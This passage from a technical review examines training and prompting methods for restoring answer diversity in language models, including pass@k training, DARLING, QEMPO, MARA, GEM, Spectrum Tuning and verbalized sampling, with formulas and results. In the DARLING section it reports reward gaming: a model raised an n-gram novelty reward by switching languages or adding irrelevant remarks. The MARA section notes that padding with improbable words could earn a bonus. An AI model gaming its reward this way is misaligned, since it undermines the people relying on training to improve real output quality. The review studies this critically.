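But a model learns many problems with the same parameters, so changing their weights can change the solution that training reaches. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of puzzle apart. Method A works on 60% of the puzzles and method B on the other 40%. If the model uses A with probability $a$, its pass@1 is $0.6a+0.4(1-a)$, which is highest when it always uses A. Its pass@2 is

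$$0.6\left[1-(1-a)^2\right]+0.4\left[1-a^2\right]$$

which is highest at $a=0.6$. The model then solves 76% of the puzzles within two attempts, while a model that always uses A solves 60%. With k = 4, the best value of $a$ is about 0.53. Pass@k training thus makes a model hedge when it is unsure which approach will work, which fits the greater variety of wrong answers in the maze experiment.

The experiments on overtraining support this reply, since restricting training to certain problems was enough to raise or lower pass@256. *POPE* (2026) calls the underlying conflict ray interference, meaning that improving on problems the model already solves competes with making progress on new ones. The reweighting criticism is therefore mathematically correct, but it doesn't make the objective pointless.

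Another objection is that the training signal disappears on the hardest problems. If all eight attempts fail, every group fails too, so all the advantages are zero, as in ordinary GRPO. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite Yu (2025), who argues that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. Their own method learns from problems where every attempt fails by making the wrong attempts it sampled less likely.

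### One success is enough

Pass@k objectives reward a group of attempts for containing at least one success, and they give no extra reward for several different ones. Suppose one model always gives the standard proof of a theorem, and another gives the standard proof half the time and an equally valid unusual proof the other half. Both have a pass@4 of 100%. If a model gives two correct proofs in eight attempts, each proof gets an advantage of +0.52 whether the two are identical or completely different.

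The more common proof still appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often. Pass@k Training limits this narrowing mainly because it stops reinforcing correct answers sooner, once five of the eight attempts are correct. Training a model to produce several distinct correct answers requires rewarding the differences between them directly.

The objective also does not penalize failures in the remaining attempts, because only the highest score in the group counts. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a toy problem in which a number scores higher the closer it gets to 1, but scores zero if it exceeds 1. As k grows, the best policy aims closer to 1 and scores zero more often. This suits a programmer who can run all k attempts through a set of tests, but not someone who sees only one attempt.

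Finally, these objectives need a reliable check on each answer. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, studied training without known answers, which treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct. This kind of training lowers pass@k. Adding a pass@k objective only partly reversed the loss, and performance still declined over time. The objective puts the most weight on problems where few attempts agree, which are also the problems where the most common answer is most often wrong.

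The solutions also became more uniform in length. The standard deviation of their length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true answers, but fell to between 400 and 650 with majority answers. Li and colleagues did better by having the model verify its own candidate answers when agreement was low, and by rewarding unusually long or short solutions when agreement was high. Verification helped most on the low-agreement problems, where at best it chose the right answer over 5% more often than a majority vote did.

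## Can training reward variety directly, or get it from broader data?

Pass@k Training rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, but gives no extra reward for a second, different success. Some methods reward that difference directly, while others keep the usual kind of training and change the loss or the examples that the model imitates. The results of both approaches depend on how well training distinguishes new ideas from new wording, and good unusual answers from bad ones.

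### Paying for answers that differ in meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) at Meta. Like GRPO, it samples a group of answers to each prompt, but it adds a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it:

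$$\text{Div}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the classifier finds a difference in meaning and 0 if it doesn't. DARLING multiplies this value by the quality score:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x,y_i)=r(x,y_i)\times\text{Div}_i$$

Suppose a model answers the grey cat request four times. Three answers propose "Smoky" in different words, each with a quality of 0.9, and one proposes "Gravel", with a quality of 0.6. Each "Smoky" answer proposes a different name from one of the other three answers, and the "Gravel" answer proposes a different name from all three. Each advantage in the table is an answer's reward minus the group's average reward.

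| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | DARLING reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky (each of three) | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Gravel | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

Rewarding quality alone would make "Gravel" rarer, but DARLING makes it more common. This effect weakens as "Gravel" becomes more common, because a name that the model gives with probability $q$ has an average distinctness of $1-q$. If these are the only two names and the KL penalty is negligible, their rewards are equal when $0.9(1-p)=0.6p$, where $p$ is the probability of "Smoky". The model then says "Smoky" 60% of the time, whereas rewarding quality alone would push it toward 100%.

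The same arithmetic shows how a poor answer can get a higher reward than a better one. "Gravel" would have beaten "Smoky" with any quality above 0.3. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, and if seven of them agree, the eighth gets a higher reward as long as its quality is more than a seventh of theirs. The product of quality and distinctness also depends on where the quality scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for a reward model fitted to comparisons. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking by quality unchanged but makes distinctness far more important. If all the scores are negative, the formula favors repetition.

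Mathematics avoids this difficulty because a wrong solution scores zero however unusual it is. But if all the solutions in a group are correct and equivalent, they also score zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Results in writing and mathematics

For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, using a reward model to score quality. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each model's answers in two tests, and the number of different meanings per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. DARLING leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the table shows both methods with and without that step.

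| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING, with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING recovers all the variety that GRPO removes. It also scores higher for quality than ordinary GRPO, but much of that gain comes from dropping the division. DARLING leads GRPO without the division by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on creative writing. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, it scores slightly below ordinary GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%), a difference within the margin of error.

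NoveltyBench groups answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgments as DARLING's own classifier, so its diversity scores may share the reward's errors. A separate creative-writing benchmark, judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives some independent support, rating DARLING 905 and GRPO 659.

One of the paper's examples suggests that such a classifier may accept differences that don't matter to the user. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, the model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but the user, who wanted only a shop's name, would probably call them the same.

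In mathematics, a program checked the answers, and a second classifier, trained on another language model's labels, judged whether two solutions were equivalent. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING reached a pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 at pass@128. The gain was largest on HMMT, the hardest competition, where the smaller model's pass@128 rose from 26.7% to 39.2%. Dropping the division made little difference in mathematics, so more of the gain there comes from rewarding distinctness.

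Li and colleagues also tried a measure of difference that takes less compute, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. In chat, it kept quality high but produced only 3.59 different meanings. In mathematics, the model learned to raise its reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's. Multiplying the difference score by quality didn't prevent this, because adding odd remarks to a correct solution doesn't make it incorrect.

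### Why entropy need not mean different ideas

An entropy bonus needs no classifier. *Taming the Thinker* (2026) describes token-level entropy as the model's uncertainty about the next token. The entropy of a whole answer is the expected sum of its token-level entropies.

The sum counts a choice between synonyms the same as a choice between ideas. Suppose one model always suggests the name "Smoky" but picks evenly among 16 ways of phrasing the suggestion, so its entropy is $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. Another model picks evenly among four names and always uses the same phrasing, so its entropy is 2 bits. The first model has twice the entropy even though it only ever suggests one name. Long answers offer many more choices of wording, so a model can get most of an entropy bonus without varying its ideas.

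Entropy and variety of meaning often fall together. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that during reinforcement learning, the entropy of the first token dropped steadily while the outputs became more alike in meaning and style. But raising entropy won't necessarily restore the lost variety of meaning.

Researchers also want to preserve entropy to keep training effective. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reviews studies which found that models gain accuracy early in training by losing entropy, then stop improving once it has collapsed. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many common algorithms reduce entropy during training, and that even numerical precision affects how it changes. They control entropy directly by adjusting the advantages or by adapting the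 limits on how far each update can raise or lower a token's probability. Their models performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks. This is evidence that entropy helps exploration, whether or not users see more varied ideas.

### Raising entropy while holding quality fixed

An entropy bonus sets a fixed price for spread and lets quality fall as far as that price allows. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reverse the arrangement. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the distribution with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least as high as RLHF's. The solution is

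$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\lambda\,r(x,y))$$

where λ is large enough to meet the quality requirement. RLHF's own solution also meets the requirement, so the highest-entropy solution can't have less entropy than RLHF's. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also keeps the model as close to the reference model as RLHF would:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\lambda_2/(\lambda_2+1)}\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2+1}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

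Pan and colleagues set these coefficients by hand instead of solving for them, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the trained models. They trained four small open models on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o score the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. QEMPO beat RLHF on both quality and average diversity in all four models. The diversity gains were 1.2 to 2.5 points on scores of around 40. In three of the four models, diversity of vocabulary increased much more than diversity of meaning, as one would expect from a method that rewards entropy.

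The same experiments independently tested Soft Preference Learning (SPL), and its results were unstable. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPL had the lowest diversity of all the methods and lowered the model's quality score from 7.67 to 6.71. Pan and colleagues attribute this to SPL's separate coefficients for entropy and closeness to the reference model, but their own loss for training on preference pairs is the same as SPL's. Setting $\alpha=(1+\lambda_2)/\lambda_1$ and $\beta=\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ in the SPL loss gives QEMPO-KL, and setting $\beta$ to zero gives QEMPO. The comparison therefore shows that this loss depends strongly on its coefficients, not that one method is more stable than the other.

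A separate experiment used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because the model could reduce its loss on a failed problem by making its wrong answers more varied. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. After this change, pass@1 stayed close to RLHF's, and pass@k was higher than RLHF's for large k, especially on harder problems. The model can still increase entropy by writing the same correct solution in many different ways.

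### Giving every good answer the same target

GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that the usual objective has a narrow optimum, propose changing the rewards so that the optimum becomes broad. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold τ. Among the sampled answers that reach it, MARA picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. Every answer $y$ that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

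$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Putting $\bar r$ into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(y)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the earlier example, the standard proof has a reference probability of 10% and the unusual valid proof has 0.1%. With β = 0.1, MARA raises the reward of the unusual proof from 1 to 1.46. At the optimum, each proof has a probability of almost 50%, compared with 99% and 1% under the original rewards.

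In the experiment where Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a 1 or a 2, the model learned in many runs with MARA to give both numbers about equally often, and it was correct as often as with ordinary training.

The results were weaker in open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and tested it with another. They compared MARA with RLOO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it modifies, and included a version of MARA with a forward-KL penalty.

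| Training | Score from the test reward model | Different answers | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version produced more functionally different answers than RLOO, by about two standard errors. The standard version's gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Neither version recovered any of the lost embedding distance.

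GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. With MARA, the model found between 4% and 13% more unique high-scoring molecules than the baseline, though not all of these gains were statistically significant. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules did not clearly improve, and in one comparison it fell from 67 to 59. The additional molecules thus came mostly from groups that the baseline had already found.

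One likely reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of complete texts, not of ideas. If one idea has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, a uniform distribution over texts gives the first idea a hundred times the probability of the second. The bonus also grows as an answer becomes less likely under the reference model, so padding an answer with improbable words raises the bonus, as long as the answer still passes the threshold. For chat, the threshold is an upper percentile of the reward model's scores in each batch, so any nonsense that the reward model overrates would receive a large bonus.

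*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of reaching it. Training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so if there are only two outcomes, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, they get about 53% and 47%. Unlike MARA, this method gives better outcomes more probability even among the good ones, but bad outcomes also keep some probability unless their reward is zero.

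### Fine-tuning that takes less from other answers

Models often start losing variety during SFT, before training uses any reward. The standard SFT loss is cross-entropy, $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that it narrows a model's outputs most noticeably when the dataset is small.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), which treats learning as moving probability from other tokens to the demonstrated one. GEM makes sparse, targeted transfers instead of taking probability from every alternative without limit. The paper proves that this can match the data distribution under a reverse KL divergence with an added reward for entropy. If that reward has weight γ and an answer's share of the data is $p$, the ideal model gives the answer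 a probability proportional to $p^{1/(1+\gamma)}$. With γ = 1, a split of 80% "Smoky" and 20% "Ash" in the data becomes about 67% and 33%.

This formula can't create variety from a single demonstration, because the only answer in the data keeps a probability of 100%. GEM's benefit on such data must come from how training moves toward the ideal and how much of the base model it leaves intact. With Llama-3.1-8B and repeated sampling, GEM scored 5 points higher than cross-entropy on chat and 8 points higher on code generation. It often matched the baselines with half as many samples. It also reduced the alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, by 83%.

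GEM has no separate measure of answer quality. It uses the demonstrations as its standard and preserves alternatives from the base model, both good and bad. Poor answers can therefore survive training without the model exploiting a flaw in GEM.

### Training on tasks with many valid answers

Broader training data can supply the varied answers that aligned models lack. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks that call for varied answers, drawn from over 40 sources. The tasks include survey responses from different people, poems in a given form and random draws from probability distributions.

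In Spectrum Tuning, each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order. In a task about cat names, the model might read "names that owners gave to grey cats" and then have to predict "Ash", "Smoky", "Ash" and "Gravel". For the first name, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible names. For later names, it can also learn from the earlier ones. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on these outputs. If name $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the average loss is $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, which is lowest when $q_i=p_i$. Training lasts for one pass over the data, so the model can't simply memorize the lists.

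Sorensen and colleagues tested three model families on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. The clearest benefit of Spectrum tuning was in the probabilities the models assigned. In one task, Gemma-3-12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey after seeing some of their other answers. The instruction-tuned version was right almost as often as the Spectrum-tuned version (40.4% against 42.6%), but it put little probability on answers other than its top guess. As a result, it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of under 2%, while the Spectrum-tuned version gave it about 26% (converted from average losses of 4.10 and 1.36).

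Most of this benefit comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary instruction tuning causes. The base version of Gemma had an average loss of 1.50, close to Spectrum Tuning's. Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss in 14, but it raised accuracy in only three and lowered it in two. The paper also reports that models trained with Spectrum Tuning often cover more of the valid outputs than base and instruction-tuned models do.

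Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and does not train it to be a chat assistant, so these results don't show that an assistant could keep this variety through later preference training. The data also define what counts as good, so the best-fitting model reproduces any skew in a survey sample or mediocrity in a collection of poems. In the coverage test, programs check whether outputs are valid and count every different string as new, so a spelling change could count as variety if the checker accepts it.

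### More data from a single teacher

Adding training data does not necessarily make it broader. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines how to adapt a model to a new domain that has no human preference data. In the main test, human preferences covered summaries of Reddit posts, and the target was summaries of news articles. One approach was pseudo-labeling, in which a larger teacher model summarized the news articles and the researchers labeled each of its summaries as preferred to the article's original reference summary.

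The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT alone. The win rate is the percentage of news summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference. Diversity is the average embedding distance between 16 summaries of the same text.

| SFT data | Win rate on news | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| Reddit and news | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 83.4% | 0.07–0.08 |

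Diversity was just as low when the researchers followed SFT with DPO or similar methods on the teacher's data. Reinforcement learning on the same data kept more variety (0.22 to 0.25), possibly because the model learned from its own samples instead of copying the teacher's text.

The teacher's skill explains only part of the improvement in win rate. Training on the same teacher's summaries of Reddit posts instead gave a win rate of only 44.2% on news, while a tenth of its news summaries worked as well as the full set. Examples from the right domain therefore mattered more than the amount of data. However, they were all in one teacher's style, which is consistent with the sharp narrowing of the Olmo 3 Think model's output after SFT on the output of two teachers.

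Part of the collapse is visible as a repeated template. About 10% of the student's summaries began with "The article discusses" and then covered what the author argues and recommends. The teacher used this template at nearly the same rate, while human reference summaries used it about 0.2% of the time. The judge model compared one summary at a time with the reference, so it could not penalize a style repeated across articles.

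A narrow range of summaries may be acceptable for news, where readers want the same facts each time. The researchers recommend pseudo-labeling for such tasks but not for creative ones. On a separate safety test, pseudo-labeling with most training methods raised the share of Llama's responses that passed a moderation system from about 40% to over 95%. However, the study measured diversity only for summaries.

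## Why does asking for several answers with probabilities restore variety?

Changing how a model is trained requires access to its weights, which most users of commercial assistants don't have. Verbalized sampling (VS) needs only a prompt that asks the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it alongside their theory of typicality bias, report that it makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request. Most of the gain in their experiments comes from asking for several answers. The probabilities usually add less, though they may matter more for stories.

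### The prompt and its variants

The published prompt tells the model to write five possible responses to each query, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. For the grey cat request, a model might write "Smoky" (0.35), "Ash" (0.25), "Misty" (0.15), "Pebble" (0.10) and "Gravel" (0.05). Someone who wants a single name can have a program draw one in proportion to these numbers. They sum to 0.90, so the program first rescales them to sum to 1, and "Smoky" comes up 39% of the time.

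Zhang and colleagues tested this prompt, VS-Standard, and two variants. VS-CoT adds an instruction to reason step by step before writing the list. VS-Multi adds a request for more answers after each batch, so the model's earlier answers are in its context when it writes new ones.

Users can also ask for less typical answers by setting a probability limit, such as requiring every response to have a probability below 0.10. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, lower limits generally produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. The model writes the probabilities itself, so nothing enforces the limit.

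A low ceiling works badly when a question has few valid answers. On such questions, GPT-4.1 found the most answers with a ceiling near 0.1 and fewer at 0.01, and the share of correct answers gradually fell as the ceiling dropped. Below 0.01, models often returned nothing. This makes sense because if a question has 20 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.05, which is above a ceiling of 0.01.

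### The theory and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation with a model so collapsed that it always gives the same response to the same prompt. If someone asks it for a joke about coffee, it always tells the base model's most likely one, $y^*$. If someone asks for $k$ jokes, its one fixed response is a list, and picking from the list at random gives each joke the same chance. If someone asks for $k$ jokes with probabilities, the fixed response also contains weights $\hat p_i$, and a program can pick by weight. The three procedures give

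$$P_{\text{direct}}(y^*)=1,\qquad P_{\text{list}}(y_i)=\frac{1}{k},\qquad P_{\text{VS}}(y_i)=\hat p_i$$

Only verbalized sampling (VS) can reproduce an uneven distribution, such as a base model's. Answers are drawn according to their stated probabilities, so if every stated probability is within ε of the base model's probability for that answer, the chance of drawing the answer is too.

The proof shows that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that it does. It assumes that the list contains every possible answer and that each stated probability equals the base model's. An aligned model can list all 50 US states, but not every possible story. Any one 200-word story also has a minute probability under the base model. If an aligned model writes five stories and gives each a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, those numbers can't be the probabilities of the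 texts. At best, they estimate how common each kind of story is. The error bound doesn't help, because even an ε of 0.01 is far larger than the probability of any one story.

The theory also doesn't fit how Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments. For creative writing, factual questions and dice rolls, they pooled the answers from every list and ignored the stated probabilities. Under the theory, pooled answers from a collapsed model are evenly spread whether or not the model states probabilities. So the theory gives no reason to expect VS to beat a plain list in these experiments.

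VS usually beats a plain list, which suggests that asking for probabilities changes the answers a model writes. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues offer the informal reason that the request "relieves the pressure to produce a single 'typical' answer". A test of seven ways to define the number fits this account. Some were simple, such as a plain probability or a percentage, and others were technical quantities, such as perplexity, that a model can hardly calculate for its own text as it writes. All seven increased diversity, and none had a clear overall advantage. The accuracy of the numbers therefore seems to matter less than getting the model to consider a range of answers.

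### How much of the gain comes from the list?

Zhang and colleagues compared VS with direct requests and with plain lists, keeping the total number of answers the same. For creative writing, they collected 30 answers to each prompt, with five answers per list, from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude-4-Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They measured embedding distance, shown here as a percentage, and asked people to rate how much the two answers in a pair differed on a scale from 1 to 4.

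For factual questions, the researchers used 40 prompts such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 valid answers. They collected 100 answers per prompt, 20 per list, and measured coverage, the share of valid answers that appeared. In the dice test, models simulated 600 rolls, five per list, and the researchers measured the KL divergence from a fair die, where lower is better. The last column of the table shows how much of VS-Standard's improvement over direct requests is also achieved by a plain list.

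| Task | Direct | Plain list | VS-Standard | Share of gain from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |
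| Factual questions, coverage | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Dice, divergence from fair | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 97% |

For jokes, factual questions and dice, nearly all the added variety comes from asking for a list. In one example, five direct requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke five times. In a list, the previous answers are in the model's context, which makes it less likely to repeat them. One list of 20 different states covers 40% of the 50 states, while 100 separate requests for a state might mostly return California.

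*Failure to Mix* (2025) gives some direct evidence for this mechanism. It asked models to answer "1" with a given probability. With one answer per call, every model went almost directly from nearly never answering "1" to nearly always answering it as the target probability rose. With two answers per call, the first still followed this pattern, but the second seemed to compensate for it. With ten answers per call, the number of 1s varied less from call to call than it would with independent draws. A list can therefore produce the right overall frequencies without being random. The dice test measured only overall frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the rolls in a list were independent.

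Measured by embedding distance, a plain list accounts for more than half of the gain in story diversity, but human raters saw almost no improvement from it. The choice of model doesn't explain this difference, because all the stories in the human study came from DeepSeek-R1, and embedding distance for that model's stories rose from 24.8 with direct requests to 41.8 with a plain list and 49.0 with VS. The raters judged only plot, while embeddings also reflect setting and vocabulary, so a plain list may have changed the setting and wording of the stories more than their plots.

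The human study is too small to settle how VS compares with plain lists. It covered ten topics per task, with three pairs of answers per topic for each method. For eight of the topics, each rater saw answers from only one method, which left four raters per method. Some of the 0.30-point gap between plain lists and VS could therefore come from one group of raters being stricter. Zhang and colleagues emphasize an overall gain of 25.7% in human ratings, but that figure matches the result for poems. Ratings rose by 12% for stories and 64% for jokes.

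The examples show a clear difference between VS and direct requests. When Zhang and colleagues directly asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", all three examples were about a woman called Elara who vanished from the bed she shared with a man called Liam. With VS, one story was about a friend who announced by email that he was moving to Patagonia, another was about the last star in the universe going out, and a third was about a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song.

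VS-CoT and VS-Multi often did better still. VS-CoT raised embedding distance to 25.8 for poems and 38.2 for stories, and VS-Multi raised coverage of the factual questions to 0.71. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain list with step-by-step reasoning or repeated requests for plain lists in one conversation, so the extra gain could come from the reasoning or the repeated requests rather than the probabilities.

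### Simulated donors and synthetic training data

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the stated probabilities to choose between answers. They simulated real conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. They gave models the personas of the people who had been asked to donate and had GPT-4.1 play the persuader. They then compared the donations in 200 simulated conversations with the real donations.

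At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program chose one at random. In one version, the model wrote five replies and the program weighted its choice by the probabilities the model stated. In the other, the model decided how many replies to write and each was equally likely to be chosen. The table shows two measures, each averaged across models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, and is 0 when they match. The other measure is the average difference between each simulated donation and the real one.

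| Method | Gap between distributions | Difference per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Plain list | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| VS, five replies, chosen by probability | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| VS, model sets the number, chosen evenly | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on real conversations | 0.119 | 0.608 |

VS matched the overall spread of donations much better than direct requests did, so it could help researchers who want to simulate a realistic population. With VS, DeepSeek-R1 matched the distribution slightly better than the fine-tuned model did (0.114). However, VS was hardly better than direct requests at predicting what each person gave.

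The version that ignored the stated probabilities did better than the version that used them. The two versions also differed in the number of replies, so the result doesn't prove that choosing by probability made the replies worse. But the experiment provides no evidence that choosing by probability helped, although the theory relies on this step.

VS also improved synthetic training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and another model solved them. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the questions and solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with VS-Standard and 37.5% with VS-Multi. Asking for a list accounts for about two-thirds of the difference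 between direct requests and VS-Standard.

In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to write convincing but wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, which can teach a model what to avoid. When asked directly, it produced a wrong solution only 34% of the time. This rose to 65% with a plain list and 74% with VS-Standard. A model trained on correct solutions alone scored 34.1% on GSM8K. Adding wrong solutions from VS-Standard raised its accuracy to 36.6%, while adding those from plain lists lowered it to 33.4%. The two sets of wrong solutions had the same average embedding distance, 0.15, so greater variety probably doesn't explain the difference.

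### How much of a base model's variety comes back?

Zhang and colleagues also tested VS at different stages of post-training. They used Tulu-3, a family of open models built on Llama-3.1-70B, whose developers published checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. On the poem task, the base model's embedding distance was 45.4%. With direct requests, the distance was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With VS, it stayed at about 30% at every stage.

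After DPO, VS kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept 23.8%. The VS score was already about 30% after SFT, so DPO seems to have removed very little of the variety that VS can recover. The other third of the base model's diversity had already been lost by the end of SFT.

A different prompt recovered much of the lost diversity here without any training, which is good evidence against the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changing how people use a finished model isn't enough to fix diversity collapse. But the comparison covers only one task and one model family. It also measures only how different the poems were from each other, not whether they resembled the ones the base model would have written. Some of the base model's variety may have come from poor or off-topic text, which isn't worth restoring.

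VS also fails to recover some valid answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of aligned models with the corresponding layers from the base models, then gave the original and modified models the same VS prompt. On open-ended questions, the modified models gave the most diverse answers in all three model families, and their precision remained high.

### What do the stated probabilities describe?

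A stated probability of 0.35 for "Smoky" could mean the chance that the aligned model answers "Smoky" to a direct request, the chance that the base model does, or the share of real grey cats with that name. The evidence rules out the first meaning in many cases and gives some support to the other two.

To test the connection with pretraining, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to list every answer to "Name a US state" with probabilities, and averaged the results of ten trials. They compared the averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the RedPajama frequencies was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for an even spread over the 50 states.

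Direct requests gave divergences of 16.2 and 14.9 because the models kept naming the same few states. KL divergence is infinite if a state in the reference never appears in the sample, so the exact values depend on the small probability used in place of zero. Even so, the stated probabilities clearly don't describe how often these models name each state when asked for just one.

The match with RedPajama is less direct evidence about a base model, because how often a name appears on the web can differ from how often a base model would give it when asked for a state. New York and Washington are the first and third most frequent names in the collection, surely in part because they are also city names. A model could also get close to these frequencies by knowing which states are large or famous, without access to what it would have answered before post-training. Zhang and colleagues call the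 test a proof of concept, and it covers a single question with an unusually short list of possible answers.

Independent researchers have found the same gap between what models state and how they sample. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%.

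The gap was measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. If the target is 70% A and the model always answers A, the distance is 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. A list of examples did as well as stated probabilities, which is further evidence that most of the improvement in simple tasks comes from the list. But the prompt already contained the target, so describing it took little more than copying, and the test mainly shows how badly the model samples.

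*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a similar failure across many kinds of distribution. When each sample came from a separate call, ten of eleven models failed every statistical test.

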